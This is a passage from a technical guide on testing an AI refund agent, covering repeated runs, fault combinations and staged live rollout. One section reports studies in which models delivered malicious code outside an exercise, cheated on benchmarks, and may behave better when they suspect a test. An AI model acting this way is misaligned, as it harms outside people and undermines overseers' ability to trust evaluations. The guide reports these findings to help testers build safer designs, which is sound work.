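Running each case more than once shows whether its failures are consistent. In Gupta's travel-booking tests, a simple agent succeeded in 87.5% of single runs but completed only 75% of tasks on both of two attempts. If the first figure is an average over both attempts, a quarter of the tasks succeeded once and failed once, and none failed twice. With only one run per task, about half of those inconsistent tasks would have appeared to pass.

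But ten runs of one case provide less information than single runs of ten cases, because the same untidy record may cause trouble every time. The formula that Kohli used to count effective votes also works here. For 30 cases with ten runs each, and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same case, the effective number of runs is

30 × 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55.

With no failures, the upper limit is then about 5% instead of 1%. The correlation has to be estimated from earlier tests, since runs without failures can't show how failures cluster. Design 1 avoids the problem by using 300 different cases and counting a case as failed if any of its three runs fails. The cases also need variety, because cases from a single warehouse could all share a date format that happens to cause no trouble.

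Testers can calculate a margin of error that allows for clusters. Zhou and colleagues drew a random sample of their tasks, with repeats allowed, kept all the runs of each chosen task together, and recalculated the result. They did this 10,000 times and took a 95% interval from the spread of results. The method doesn't work when nothing fails, because every sample gives zero.

### Choosing which combinations to test

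With 15 fault types, there are 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. Testing each pair 300 times with a single choice of injection points would take 31,500 runs.

The first pairs of faults to test are those that remove both a fact and its backup, those that disable a safeguard while triggering the fault it should stop, and those that have already occurred together in the shop's records. Lineage-driven fault injection can find the first kind automatically. Queueing models such as those of Isaacs and colleagues can narrow the choice of load settings. All of this is established practice, but the automatic search is less reliable with agents because their behaviour varies.

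Testers could screen the remaining pairs by injecting three faults at once. Thirty-five groups of three can cover all 105 pairs, with each pair appearing exactly once. For example, if the three faults in a group cause added failure rates of 10%, 20% and 5% when tested alone, and they act independently, together they should cause about 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 32%. A much higher rate suggests that the faults make each other worse, and the testers can then run the three pairs separately. They need to confirm that all three faults occurred, because a lost request may end the run before the others occur.

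### Why a passed test may mislead

A small test environment can hide overload, as OpenAI's staging cluster did, and results from one type of machine don't apply directly to another. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, a 300% surge caused lasting trouble only when the normal load was at least 3.5 sessions a minute. With a newer type of graphics processor, that threshold rose to 5.5. Testers should therefore remeasure capacity after any hardware change and express loads as a share of that capacity.

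Simulated customers are usually more patient than real ones. If testers replay last month's messages, for example, no one writes again because the test system is slow, so the test leaves out the loop in design 4. Testers could add repeat messages at the rate seen in real records, then at twice that rate.

A model update can make a test result out of date. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. In 60% of runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3% of runs.

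It is unclear how much of that drop is real, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. A model that thinks it is being graded might behave better than it would in live use, and the researchers could not tell whether the later models were better behaved or just better at recognising tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. This complicated its results in a different way, since a model that thinks nothing is real might behave worse than it would in live use.

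Other evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a farming game that records how many animals an agent kills, telling Claude Sonnet 5 that it was in an evaluation cut the figure from 19% to 10%, but telling Claude Haiku 4.5 made no clear difference. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line about a benchmark cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. These results came from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

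Asking the agent afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while doing the task, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

A refund agent might suspect a test if every customer had a made-up name or every order cost a round number. To check for this, testers could run design 1 with ordinary prompts, then with an added line saying that the case is a test, and then with real past requests. If the added line changes the failure rate, the ordinary result is a poor guide to live behaviour. If the rate stays the same, that is only weak reassurance, because the agent may already have suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less trust. This problem affects the burst test less,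 because much of its result depends on queues, deadlines and retry settings.

### From sandbox to limited live use

The tests below are ordered from least to most potential harm. Moving from calculations to simulations to real systems is established practice, as are shadow traffic and small live trials, but the assignment of designs to stages is a proposal.

| Stage | What to run | When to move on |
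|---|---|---|
| 1. Calculation and simulation | Queue models for designs 2, 3 and 4 | The team knows which loads and settings look dangerous |
| 2. Sandbox with a fake payment tool | Design 5 first, then 1 and 6, with containment on and off | All three pass |
| 3. Full-sized copy | Designs 2, 3 and 4, with containment on and off | The service and its reviewers recover unaided |
| 4. Shadow traffic | Design 1 on copies of real requests, with containment on | Failure rates match the sandbox, or the team can explain the difference |
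| 5. Limited live use | Ordinary cases, then a few injected faults, with payments held for a day | No wrong payment gets past the hold |

Design 5 runs first in the sandbox because the other tests rely on the sandbox's containment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

For the live stage, the shop could begin with 1% of its cases, or 100 a day. Staff would audit the refusals, in addition to the automatic check on each held payment. After three days without an error, the shop would have 300 cases and an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate. Three more days without an error, at 10% of cases, would add 3,000 cases and lower the limit to about 0.1%. Those limits assume that the six days are typical, so a trial that ends before a big sale gives little evidence of how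 the service will cope with the returns.

The shop should stop the trial and send new cases to staff if a wrong payment gets past the hold, if the audit finds a cluster of wrong refusals, or if the review queue grows for two hours in a row. After any model change, it should repeat design 1 in the sandbox before the new model handles live cases.
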